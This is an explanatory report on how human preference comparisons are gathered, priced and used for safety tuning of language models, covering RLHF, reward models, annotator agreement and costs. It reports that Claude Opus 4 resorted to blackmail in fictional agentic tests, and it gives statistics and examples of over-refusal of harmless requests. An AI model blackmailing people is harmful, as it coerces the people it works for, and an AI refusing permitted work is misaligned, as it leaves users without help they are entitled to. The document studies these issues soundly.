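# Human Preference Data for Safety Tuning: What It Costs and What It Leaves Out

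## How human judgements become safety training data

Human preference data records people's judgements about how a language model should answer. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The model gains knowledge and fluency from this text, but it also picks up the insults and falsehoods in it. Developers then train the model further on smaller, more carefully chosen data, which is called fine-tuning. Safety tuning is the part of fine-tuning meant to make the model avoid harmful answers and actions. Much of it has relied on human judgement, because people can recognise a harmful answer far more easily than they can write a formula for one.

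Developers usually turn such judgements into model behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, still calls the dominant method. Two papers from 2022 describe it in detail. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI explained how they made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic described training a chat assistant and gathering data specifically about harm. Companies still use paid workers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among their jobs. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*,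 a chapter of an online book on RLHF, that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the newest models' preference data comes from people and how much from other models.

### One prompt, from the keyboard to the model

Bai and colleagues give the example of a request for help planning a bank robbery. The person typing it is an annotator, someone paid to write prompts, write model answers or compare answers. The request is a red-team prompt because the annotator wrote it to draw a harmful answer. The model replies with two answers. If answer A declines and explains why, while answer B sets out a plan, the annotator marks B as more harmful. That judgement is one comparison, a human verdict on which of two answers to the same prompt is better or less harmful. The annotator then writes another message, continuing the chat from the marked answer, so a typical conversation in Bai and colleagues'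 project yielded about four comparisons.

At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons, although they overlap heavily.

Annotators are asked to judge different things in different projects. Bai and colleagues mostly let their workers decide what "harmful" meant, while Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Coyne argues that an annotator can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide independent evidence about what is harmful, or exercise some authority on behalf of the public. Developers seldom specify which of these roles they want annotators to play, though the choice affects whom they should hire and how they should handle disagreements between annotators.

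The comparisons go next into a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model.) Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts words, with one that gives a score. They want the scores to predict the annotators' choices, and the standard link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

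P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) - r(A)))

If the reward model gives the refusal a score of 1.5 and the robbery plan 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that people will prefer the refusal about 73% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding ten to both scores would not change it.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices more probable. For each comparison, the penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the annotator's choice. In the robbery example, the loss is about 0.31 if the annotator preferred the refusal and 1.31 if the annotator preferred the plan, so a wrong prediction changes the scores more than a right one. After tens of thousands of these adjustments, the reward model can score answers that no annotator has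 seen.

The last stage relies on that ability. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human looks at these answers. Developers normally subtract a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, partly because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on. They use their own judgement to set the size of the penalty, and Bai and colleagues set theirs so low that they suspected it was unnecessary.

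*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to use the same comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats an answer's reward as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the model in training and its probability under the starting model. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest corrections for pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. The method removes a good deal of engineering, but people still have to make the comparisons.

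### Prompts, demonstrations and comparisons

People write prompts, write demonstrations (a prompt paired with an answer for the model to imitate), and compare answers. Training a model to imitate demonstrations is called supervised fine-tuning, and it commonly comes before training the reward model. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, 33,000 with rankings and 31,000 with no human label. The unlabelled prompts were used only in the reinforcement learning stage. The prompts came partly from annotators and partly from OpenAI's customers.

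Variety is the main expense in producing prompts, which are often only a sentence long, because the hundredth request that one person invents tends to resemble the first ninety-nine. Bai and colleagues added 369,000 prompts to the 137,000 they already had by showing a language model about ten good human prompts at a time and having it write more. This method easily increases the number of prompts, but it is much less clear whether it adds subjects that the original writers never thought of. Lambert notes that prompts "dictate the training distribution of topics", so a subject missing from them will also be missing from every answer and comparison built on them.

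Demonstrations cost more because somebody has to write a good answer, and a medical or legal question may need an expert. Rafailov and colleagues observe that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A person can compare two answers without being able to write either. A demonstration also gives the model only one acceptable reply to the robbery request, without showing which other replies would have been nearly as good and which would have been dangerous.

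Comparisons supply that missing contrast, and each takes less work than writing an answer. They are expensive because developers need many of them and they go out of date quickly. Different models write differently, so developers prefer comparisons between answers from the current model or a close relative, and a batch gathered on last year's model loses some of its value. A comparison is also incomplete in its own way, because it records which answer was better but not whether either was good. If one answer gives a full plan for the robbery and the other gives half of one, the annotator can correctly mark the half-plan as less harmful, and the reward model will learn to score it higher.

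Preference data trains a model to give the responses that annotators reward, which are not necessarily the safe ones. When collecting training data for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators put helpfulness first, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful. The researchers reported that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it followed instructions in most cases, even where this could lead to real harm.

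### Coverage of prompts, answers and tasks

The labels in a dataset are easy to count and the total is easy to advertise, but coverage is harder to measure. Coverage is how far the training data includes the kinds of prompts, answers and tasks that occur when people use the model. Anything unlike the training data is out of distribution, and the model's behaviour there depends on how well it generalises.

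Coverage of prompts concerns what people ask, in which form and in which language. InstructGPT's data was more than 96% English. A safety dataset with the same mix would contain hardly any harmful requests in Thai or Swahili, even if it had thousands in English. InstructGPT could still follow instructions in languages that were very rare in its training data, though it often replied in English. But a model that can follow instructions in French may not be as cautious in French as it is in English. Reward models also have trouble with unfamiliar prompts. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a training recipe for reasoning models, reports that prompts outside the reward model's data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, because the scores became misleading. The recipe therefore takes its reinforcement learning prompts from the reward model's own dataset, which steadies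 training but does not widen coverage.

Two datasets can contain identical prompts and still differ in the range of answers they cover. Bai and colleagues' red-team annotators picked the more harmful reply at every turn, so each conversation became more harmful as it went on. After the first exchange, the data therefore contained almost no examples of a thoughtful response to someone with bad intentions, one that explained the problem or tried to talk the person out of it. The comparisons showed the model what to avoid but gave little guidance about what to do instead. Of roughly 44,000 red-team comparisons, 42,000 were between answers from an early model, and none were between answers from the later models trained with RLHF. More labels of the same sort would not have supplied the missing kinds of answers.

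Task coverage concerns what the model is doing when the risk arises. In an agentic task, the model acts through tools over several steps, such as reading email or running code, instead of only replying in a chat. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that the vast majority of the alignment data used to train its Claude 4 models was chat-based and involved no agentic tool use. In fictional test scenarios where it acted as an agent, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour came mainly from the pretrained model and that the chat data failed to discourage it sufficiently.

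### Over-refusal

Preference data can push a model part of the way toward declining every request, which would keep it from helping with crimes but also make it useless. Over-refusal means declining or hedging on a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program. The words "kill" and "python" make it resemble a question about killing an animal. The tests in *XSTest* (2023) also pointed to oversensitivity to particular words and phrases as the cause.

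Bai and colleagues ran into the problem early, when some of their models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user voiced the slightest displeasure. They suggest that a reply such as "I can't answer that" is probably enough to earn a very good score on a red-team prompt, and a model can learn to give it just by recognising which requests look harmful. Helpfulness takes many different skills and is slower to learn. Training therefore overshot on harmlessness while helpfulness lagged, which the researchers partly corrected by using a larger share of ordinary requests in the reinforcement learning stage. They also found that a reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. A reward model trained mainly on helpfulness, for example, gave high scores to harmful replies such as the robbery plan.

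Safety data therefore has to teach a model both when to help and when to decline, and a low error rate on one is no evidence of a low error rate on the other. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both error rates in 21 models with publicly available weights. They define the over-refusal rate as the probability that a model refuses a benign prompt, and the harmful compliance rate as the probability that it produces unsafe content in response to a toxic one. The table gives four of their results on OR-Bench, a test built around harmless prompts that look risky.

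| Model | Refused benign prompts | Unsafe output on toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the rate of refusing harmless requests and the rate of complying with harmful ones was -0.03, effectively zero. That is too few models to rule out a moderate correlation, and the harmful compliance figures varied substantially with the AI judge that classified the answers. The individual cases are more persuasive than the correlation. Airavata refused two in five harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the toxic ones, while Qwen kept both rates below 1%. Llama-3-8B's refusals included a request for help creating a website for debatable content, with a focus on freedom of speech.

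Newer models do better at avoiding over-refusal. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused benign requests on sensitive topics, although it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The separate filters around the publicly available version still block some legitimate work. Developers have also moved away from treating the decision as a binary choice between answering and refusing. The opening example in OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* is a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could be for a holiday show, a school project or building explosives. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. This training requires more than sorting requests into good and bad, because a person or another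 model has to judge how much of an answer is safe to give.

Developers who want this kind of data need to know what it costs, since every prompt, demonstration and comparison takes somebody's time. They also need to know what the data leaves out, which counting labels won't show. Developers also have reason to ask how little data might be enough, since LIMA, a well-known experiment from 2023, fine-tuned a capable model on only a thousand chosen examples.

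## What one human comparison costs

A comparison begins as a minute or two of somebody's time, and the wage for that time is the easiest part of the cost to find. Developers also have to recruit annotators, train them and check their work, and many hire an outside company to do all three. They then throw away some of what they bought. A rough formula for the cost of one comparison that reaches training is

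cost = [(t / 60) × w × n × (1 + c) × (1 + m) + F / N] / u

Here t is the number of minutes one judgement takes, w is hourly pay and n is the number of people who judge each pair. Checking adds a fraction c to the wage bill, and the vendor's margin adds a fraction m on top of that. F is the developer's one-time costs, such as screening tests, written instructions and software, which are spread over N comparisons. The last term, u, is the share of comparisons that are usable.

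Suppose a judgement takes a minute and a half at $15 an hour, so the wage is 37.5 cents. Suppose also, using invented but plausible figures, that three people judge each pair, checking adds 10%, the vendor adds 50%, setup costs $20,000 for 50,000 comparisons, and a fifth of the results are unusable. The cost rises to $2.82 per usable comparison, more than seven times the wage. Over half of the increase comes from asking three people instead of one. Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor judge most of the comparisons for InstructGPT, and gave cost as the reason.

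### Pay in Anthropic's red-team study

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) includes enough detail to work out the wage cost. The researchers recruited 324 people in the United States to provoke Anthropic's models into harmful answers, nearly all of them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each set of five conversations paid between $7.50 and $9.50. Workers could finish at least two sets an hour, so each conversation took at most six minutes. They earned at least $15 to $19 an hour, when California's minimum wage was $15.

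At that rate, 38,961 conversations cost about $58,000 to $74,000, which fits the researchers' figure of at least $60,000 for the crowdworkers. This estimate is slightly off because 17 workers came from another platform, Upwork, and earned $20 an hour. If every conversation produced four comparisons, each comparison cost $0.38 to $0.48. Four is a high estimate, since the researchers asked for four turns but most conversations had between one and four. With three comparisons per conversation, each would cost $0.50 to $0.63.

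Only some of this money paid for training data. Anthropic trained the harmlessness reward model on the 17,739 conversations that workers held with one early model. Worker pay for those conversations came to roughly $27,000 to $34,000. Anthropic used the other conversations to test how well different models resisted attack.

Wages were also a small part of the total cost. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineers' time and the computing needed to train and run the models raised it at least tenfold. That makes $600,000 or more, or about $3.85 per comparison at four per conversation. Anthropic would have spent some of this anyway, because it wanted the models as well as the data. But a developer who budgets only 40 cents per comparison will run short of money.

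### Screening, checking and waste

Anthropic saved money by not teaching its red-team workers a detailed definition of harm. Other developers spent more on preparing people. Ouyang and colleagues screened contractors for how well they spotted sensitive content, then kept the team to about 40 so that researchers could stay in close contact with them. *Llama 2* (2023) describes four tests that candidates had to take before they could work on Meta's chat models. The first covered grammar, reading and writing and took 50 minutes. In another, candidates graded and ranked answers to 31 questions and passed only if they agreed with Meta's own team on more than 26. In the last, they wrote answers to at least six prompts, and Meta's staff graded the answers by hand.

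*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar process that researchers at Peking University ran jointly with a local annotation company. About 200 people applied, and the 70 who passed had matched the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time. The company reviewed every batch of work. The researchers then rechecked at least a tenth of each batch and accepted it only if they agreed with 90% or more of the labels. They thought requiring 100% agreement would be unrealistic and unaffordable, and might teach annotators to copy the researchers' biases.

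Their annotators ranked each pair twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. That takes longer than asking which answer is better overall, but it seems to have saved money elsewhere. When the researchers tried the single overall question, their agreement with the annotators in these spot checks fell below 80%. Batches with agreement that low would have been sent back under the 90% rule.

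Vendors' margins are harder to determine because contracts are private. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries for about six weeks. Vendors often discount the first batches to win a customer, and give priority to buyers with large budgets or famous names. Some delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal action. Buyers can't easily postpone, since vendors schedule their workers weeks or months ahead. If the new model is late, the annotators may have to compare answers from a model its developers no longer care about.

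Buyers normally discard some of the data they pay for, even when everyone does the job properly. They expect to discard more of the early batches, while annotators and researchers are still working out what the instructions mean. Lambert thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of this data never reaches a final model. Paid-for labels can also go unused because the preference they record is weak. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers handle such data, reports that Anthropic's early assistant project left out comparisons in which the worker had expressed only the weakest available preference.

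A change of safety policy can make labels wrong long after they are delivered. Under a policy of refusing anything risky, a flat refusal beats a careful partial answer to the question about igniting fireworks. Under OpenAI's newer approach, the partial answer should win, so the old label would train a model toward the wrong response and someone has to judge the pair again. How much work this takes depends on what the annotators originally recorded. Dai and colleagues had theirs judge each answer against 14 named kinds of harm, so a developer who changed the rule on drugs, for example, would have some idea which pairs to recheck. Most of Anthropic's red-team data records which answer was worse without recording why.

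### Why Llama 2's comparisons cost more

Meta's project was far larger than Anthropic's, with 1,418,091 comparisons gathered over 14 weekly batches. Lambert estimated the cost in the newsletter Interconnects, assuming that Meta paid vendors roughly the market rate. The first post, *Llama 2*, put it at $20 million to $25 million. Within days, *Llama 2 follow-up* cut this to about $8 million because Lambert had confused whole conversations with single turns. The correction is also approximate, because one post describes the error as a factor of two while the totals differ by more than that. A total of $8 million works out to $5.64 per comparison, about 12 to 15 times the wage cost at Anthropic.

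Much of the gap comes from what the two figures include. Anthropic's 38 to 48 cents is money that reached workers. Lambert's estimate is what a customer pays a vendor, so it also covers recruitment, management, checking and profit. The work was different as well. Meta's researchers measured both datasets in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads:

| | Anthropic's harmlessness data | Meta's data for Llama 2 |
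|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 43,966 | 1,418,091 |
| Average turns per conversation | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Average tokens per answer | 46.4 | 234.1 |
| Average tokens per answer with everything before it | 152.5 | 798.5 |

Meta's answers were five times as long as Anthropic's. If judging time grew in proportion, Anthropic's wage cost would rise to about $1.90 to $2.40 per comparison. The remaining two- to threefold difference in price would cover the vendor and everything else. The two prices therefore no longer look inconsistent, though this is only a plausibility check, since people skim long answers and spend part of their time writing the next message.

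Besides choosing the better answer, Meta's annotators graded how much better it was on a four-step scale, and in the safety work they recorded which answers were safe. Meta deliberately collected longer conversations as the project went on, and the average length of an example almost doubled between the first batch and the last. Annotators became faster with practice, which offset some of the extra work. But the model was also improving, so its two answers were more often equally good, and the share of verdicts marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply. A developer can therefore pay as much for a late comparison as for an early one and learn less from it.

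Annotators preferred a safe answer to an unsafe one in only 18% of Meta's safety comparisons. Both answers were safe in 47% and both were unsafe in 35%. Spreading the full cost over only that 18% gives about $31 per comparison. This figure is too high, because a reward model can also learn from two safe answers of different quality. But anyone who wants a safe answer paired with an unsafe one should expect to pay for several comparisons to get one.

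### Many pairs from one ranking

Annotators can produce pairs much more cheaply by ranking several answers at once. A ranking of K answers yields K(K - 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Dai and colleagues collected three to six answers to each prompt, which gives 3 to 15 pairs. If ranking nine answers took ten minutes at $15 an hour, the wage would be $2.50 for the prompt, or about 7 cents a pair.

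However, the 36 pairs carry less information than 36 separate judgements. If an annotator ranks answer A above B and B above C, A's place above C follows automatically. Thirty-six independent choices have about 69 billion possible outcomes, while nine answers can be ranked in only 362,880 orders. The ranking therefore carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half the 36 bits that independent choices could carry. Each answer also appears in eight pairs, so an annotator who misreads one answer can get as many as eight labels wrong.

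Ouyang and colleagues saw the effect in training when they shuffled all the pairs together as though they were unrelated. The reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data: it learned the particular examples too closely and did worse on new ones. Each answer appeared in several pairs, so it could prompt up to K - 1 separate adjustments to the model. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which also saved computation because the reward model had to read each answer only once.

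When annotators rank several answers to each prompt, it is hard to judge the size of a dataset from its number of comparisons. InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts could have yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many answers annotators ranked per prompt, but would have covered the same range of requests. With a fixed budget, a developer may have to choose between one ranking of nine answers, which gives more labels, and several single comparisons on different prompts, which cover more requests.

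### What safety work adds

Red-team annotators' job is to elicit material that most people would rather avoid. Ganguli and colleagues consulted professionals who had dealt with harmful content at large technology companies, and followed much of their advice. The researchers warned workers about what they might see, suggested breaks and exercises, encouraged them to alternate with less unpleasant tasks, and did not require anyone to write about a particular subject. A smaller group reviewed other people's conversations. These reviewers could preview a transcript and skip it, and they shared a chat channel with the researchers.

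The professionals also recommended paying for time, because quotas add stress to work that is already stressful. The reviewers were paid this way and got at least $20 an hour. The Mechanical Turk workers, who wrote most of the attacks, were still paid piece rates, which reward speed and give people a reason to reuse an easy attack.

Reviewers reported little distress. On a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"), their average rating was 0.31 for feeling upset and 0.24 for feeling afraid, compared with 1.73 for feeling attentive. Some wrote that they found the work fun. These results are encouraging, but they come from 49 voluntary responses by 15 people, all in the group with the most support. Someone who found the job distressing and left would have been less likely to fill in the survey. The ratings also describe feelings straight after a task, so they are poor evidence about the effects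 of months of such work.

Protecting workers well adds costs that the hourly rate doesn't show, such as paid breaks, staff time and skipped transcripts. Workers should be free to avoid the subjects that disturb them most, but if they do, those subjects are likely to be scarce in the data unless the developer finds people who are willing and equipped to handle them.

Location changes the price more than any of these measures. Dai and colleagues' contract put average pay at $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, roughly half of what Anthropic's workers earned. The annotators worked eight-hour weekdays, and the team met regularly in person to relieve stress. The researchers report the pay as 1.98 to 2.56 times the local average, which implies a local average of about $3.55 an hour. So the same wage can be low by the standards of the company that will use the data and generous where the annotator lives. The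 cheapest way to get more judgements is often to hire different people, in places where wages are lower, and their judgements may differ.

Some judgements need an expert wherever the work is done. Ganguli and colleagues' workers asked models for instructions on making bombs and methamphetamine, and the researchers did not know whether the workers knew enough chemistry to tell which reply was more harmful. To a non-expert, a confident recipe that would never work may look worse than a vague one that contains the crucial step. Ouyang and colleagues generally told annotators to skip comparisons that called for expertise they lacked, which protects the quality of the labels but leaves out the comparisons where an expert would have been most useful. If a chemist charged $100 an hour and took ten minutes over a pair, the wage alone would be $16.67, about 44 times the lowest estimate for the red-team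 study. A developer could afford far fewer of these comparisons and would have to choose the prompts carefully.

### Human data and computing costs

In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues described the cost of making a model follow people's intentions as modest next to the cost of pretraining. They supported this with computing figures in petaflop/s-days, a unit equal to a million billion operations per second sustained for a day. Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. This comparison excludes wages. They said that collecting the data had also cost only a fraction of what GPT-3 did, but they didn't give the amount.

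Zhu and Kang seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They added up the estimated 2024 revenue of major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. The total was about 3.1 times the combined reported cost of the computing used to train leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

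The comparison is biased towards that result because it counts everything the labelling companies sold, for whatever purpose, but only the final training run of each model. It leaves out failed runs, experiments, hardware purchases and earlier research. A fuller account of computing would shrink the ratio and could reverse it. Revenue at outside vendors also excludes annotators whom developers employ directly, which biases the comparison the other way. The safest reading is that human data had become a major expense by 2024, comparable with a final training run. The claim in Zhu and Kang's title, qualified by "probably", is about right for this narrow comparison but too strong for AI budgets as a whole.

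Zhu and Kang's estimate of growth needs more caution. They calculate that labelling costs rose by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs rose by a factor of 1.3. An 88-fold rise in the labelling companies' combined sales would mean that their 2023 revenue was only about 1% of their 2024 revenue. Zhu and Kang attribute the number largely to Mercor, which had reportedly grown from $1 million to $100 million in annual revenue faster than any other company, and they do not expect such rates to last. Bloomberg's figures for Scale AI, which they quote, are easier to interpret. The company had about $870 million in revenue in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025.

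Safety comparisons may account for very little of this money. Zhu and Kang do not separate safety from other work, and the demand they describe is for difficult problems, often written by experts, with answers that a computer can check. For example, training SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 annotated examples. They value the examples at $60,000, assuming a price of $100 each, which they chose for the estimate. They note that human data would still be the larger cost if that price were ten times too high. At $100, one example costs as much as 18 of Llama 2's comparisons, or more than 200 of Anthropic's at the wage rate.

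Lambert likewise describes human effort as having shifted towards writing prompts and tasks at the limit of what models can do. The safety share of spending could be small. A million comparisons at Llama 2's estimated price would cost $5.6 million, or about 0.65% of Scale AI's 2024 revenue. A large developer could pay that without much difficulty, but a university group probably could not. The large developer would find it harder to buy a chemist's judgement, a prompt nobody has thought of, or a fresh set of labels after the policy changes, because ordering more ordinary comparisons doesn't supply them.

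## Why reward models need so many comparisons

A comparison contains very little information, since it records only which of two answers one person preferred. Developers need many of them partly because annotators often disagree, which makes any single label unreliable. The reward model's accuracy also rises slowly as the dataset grows, so each improvement takes more comparisons than the one before. Comparisons also go out of date, because training changes the language model's answers.

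### How often annotators agree

Ouyang and colleagues found that the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason the annotators disagreed. A second group, hired from the same vendors but without a screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. In an earlier project on summarising text, researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

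Agreement was lower at Anthropic. On about 320 examples, Bai and colleagues agreed with their crowdworkers an average of about 63% of the time, a rate they called poor. Those examples may have been unusually hard, since the reward model did several percentage points worse on them than on the full test set. The researchers had checked how well workers wrote and how varied their conversations were, on the theory that good writers would be good judges, but had not selected workers for agreement. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. At one stage, though, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data.

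An agreement rate is not an accuracy rate, but one can be estimated from the other. Suppose every pair has a right answer and two annotators each find it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 - p)²

If agreement is 0.73, p is about 0.84, which means that each annotator is wrong about one time in six. If three annotators judge the pair and the majority decides, the probability of a right answer is

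p³ + 3p²(1 - p) ≈ 0.93

Using three annotators instead of one lowers the error rate from 16% to 7% but triples the wage bill. Five annotators would lower it to about 3% and cost five times as much as one.

Ouyang and colleagues bought only one label for most comparisons "for cost reasons". If annotators' errors are random, this is a sensible way to spend the money, because a reward model learns patterns across many pairs, and random mistakes on different pairs partly cancel out. As a rule of thumb from learning theory, random errors multiply the number of examples needed by about 1/(2p - 1)², where p is the probability that a label is correct. If p is 0.84, the factor is about 2.2. For a developer who can afford 300,000 judgements, labelling 300,000 pairs once each would be as useful as having about 138,000 perfectly labelled pairs. Labelling 100,000 pairs three times each would be as useful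 as having only about 74,000. Repeated labels make more sense for test data, or for a rare and dangerous kind of request where there are few other pairs to cancel out a mistake.

### When a majority vote does not help

The estimate of 84% assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that 46% of pairs are obvious and the rest are so close that annotators pick at random. They would still agree 73% of the time, but second and third opinions on the close pairs would add no information. Annotators also tend to make the same mistakes. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. If none of three annotators clicks the link, a majority vote won't catch the problem.

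People may also disagree because their values differ, which is a harder problem because there is no error to correct. Suppose 84% of people would accept a particular joke about religion from a chatbot and 16% would not. Two people picked at random would agree 73% of the time, and a majority of three would return the larger group's view 93% of the time. These are the same numbers as before, but the vote now hides a minority opinion. Extra labels would still help by showing the developer which pairs people disagree about. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to a minority group's judgements when a text affects that group disproportionately. With one label per pair, a developer can't easily tell where this is necessary.

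Some annotators may have no settled view. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases by checking whether the same person gave similar scores to similar material. They used two existing datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. One PRISM annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

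PluriHarms contained three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. About 17% of the time, an annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded version. Gaps this large occurred 24% of the time for the reactor prompts, 22% for a pair about finding weaknesses in software, and 5% for the remaining pair. Three pairs are too few to give a general rate, but they suggest that technical wording can change a person's judgement of harm.

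Ghafouri and colleagues then estimated how inconsistency affects majority labels. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator, they divided the variation in scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 means the person's scores varied about as much within a theme as in a random set. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers also simulated panels of five people, counting a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above the middle of the scale. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

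The direction of the difference matters most because random errors cancel out as a dataset grows, but a tendency to be lenient does not. Buying more labels from the same people would only reproduce it more precisely. Still, 18.6% probably overstates the effect of inconsistency. In the appendix, panels of consistent annotators flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, but panels of inconsistent annotators also flipped it on 11. Any random half of the annotators would probably flip a few borderline cases too. The ratio is also an imperfect measure, because an annotator who carefully distinguishes a mild question about privacy from a plan to stalk someone will have widely spread scores within that theme and may look inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

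The researchers found no demographic or psychological trait that usefully predicted inconsistency, so developers can't screen for it by background. They can instead check for it by showing annotators some of the same items again later. The researchers estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget, far less than buying three labels for every item.

### What each gain in accuracy costs

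A reward model's accuracy is the share of unseen comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer that the annotator preferred. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose roughly in a straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of the number of comparisons, N. In symbols,

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₂(N)

Every doubling of the data therefore adds the same number of percentage points, b. Suppose b is one point and a developer starts with 44,000 comparisons, about the size of Anthropic's red-team dataset. The first extra point takes another 44,000 comparisons, the second takes 88,000 and the fifth takes 704,000. After five doublings, the dataset would contain 1.4 million comparisons, about as many as Meta collected for Llama 2. At the estimated Llama 2 price of $5.64 each, the first point would cost about $250,000 and the fifth about $4 million.

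The straight line is only approximate. Bai and colleagues mostly estimated it from a single pass through the data, instead of training a separate reward model on each amount of data. The trend was more regular for helpfulness or harmlessness alone than for the two mixed together. Some data from a summarisation project followed no simple trend.

Accuracy also cannot keep rising forever, because annotators make mistakes. If they are wrong 16% of the time, even a perfect reward model would match their labels only 84% of the time. InstructGPT's reward models matched the choices of the annotators they had learned from 72.4% of the time, about as often as those annotators matched one another. To see whether the reward models had learned only those particular people's tastes, Ouyang and colleagues divided the annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy fell only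 to 69.6%. The reward models had learned preferences that the groups shared, although the same company had hired and instructed all the annotators.

Gains slow partly because the early comparisons settle the obvious distinctions and leave the subtle or rare ones. Choosing better pairs is also hard. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, if the rejected answers are all obviously bad, a model may learn to refuse crudely or follow a format without learning subtler qualities such as truthfulness. If the two answers are very similar, the labels become noisy and expensive.

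A reward model also has to learn a lot from comparisons that each provide little information. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, show that fitting the simplest kind of reward model amounts to logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, on the differences between two answers' features. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters represents each prompt and answer with 4,096 numbers, and the regression has to find a weight for every one. A label that is right 84% of the time supplies at most about 0.36 bits of information about which answer is better. Pretraining helps a great deal because the features are already meaningful, but comparisons are still needed to learn which features people care about.

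### More prompts, more answers or more labels

Adding new prompts seems to help a reward model more than adding answers to the same prompts. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tested this with 11,000 maths questions. One set of experiments used every question and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. Another kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting from an eighth of the total. An eighth of the questions with 40 solutions each makes a dataset the same size as all the questions with 5 each.

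At equal sizes, the reward models trained on more questions were better at picking a correct solution from 4 or 64 candidates. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so human disagreement played no part, and the benefit may differ in size for judgements of harm. But the result gives developers a reason to spend money on new prompts before buying more answers to old ones.

More data improved the language model itself much less. Hou and colleagues gathered over 200,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. During training, performance on most reasoning tests rose quickly and then levelled off, although the reward model's scores kept rising. Larger reward models helped with reasoning, but a smaller one gave better results on AlignBench, which they used to test general preferences. They suggest that the larger model may have fitted noise in the human data. If that is right, disagreement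 between annotators also limits how much a larger reward model can help.

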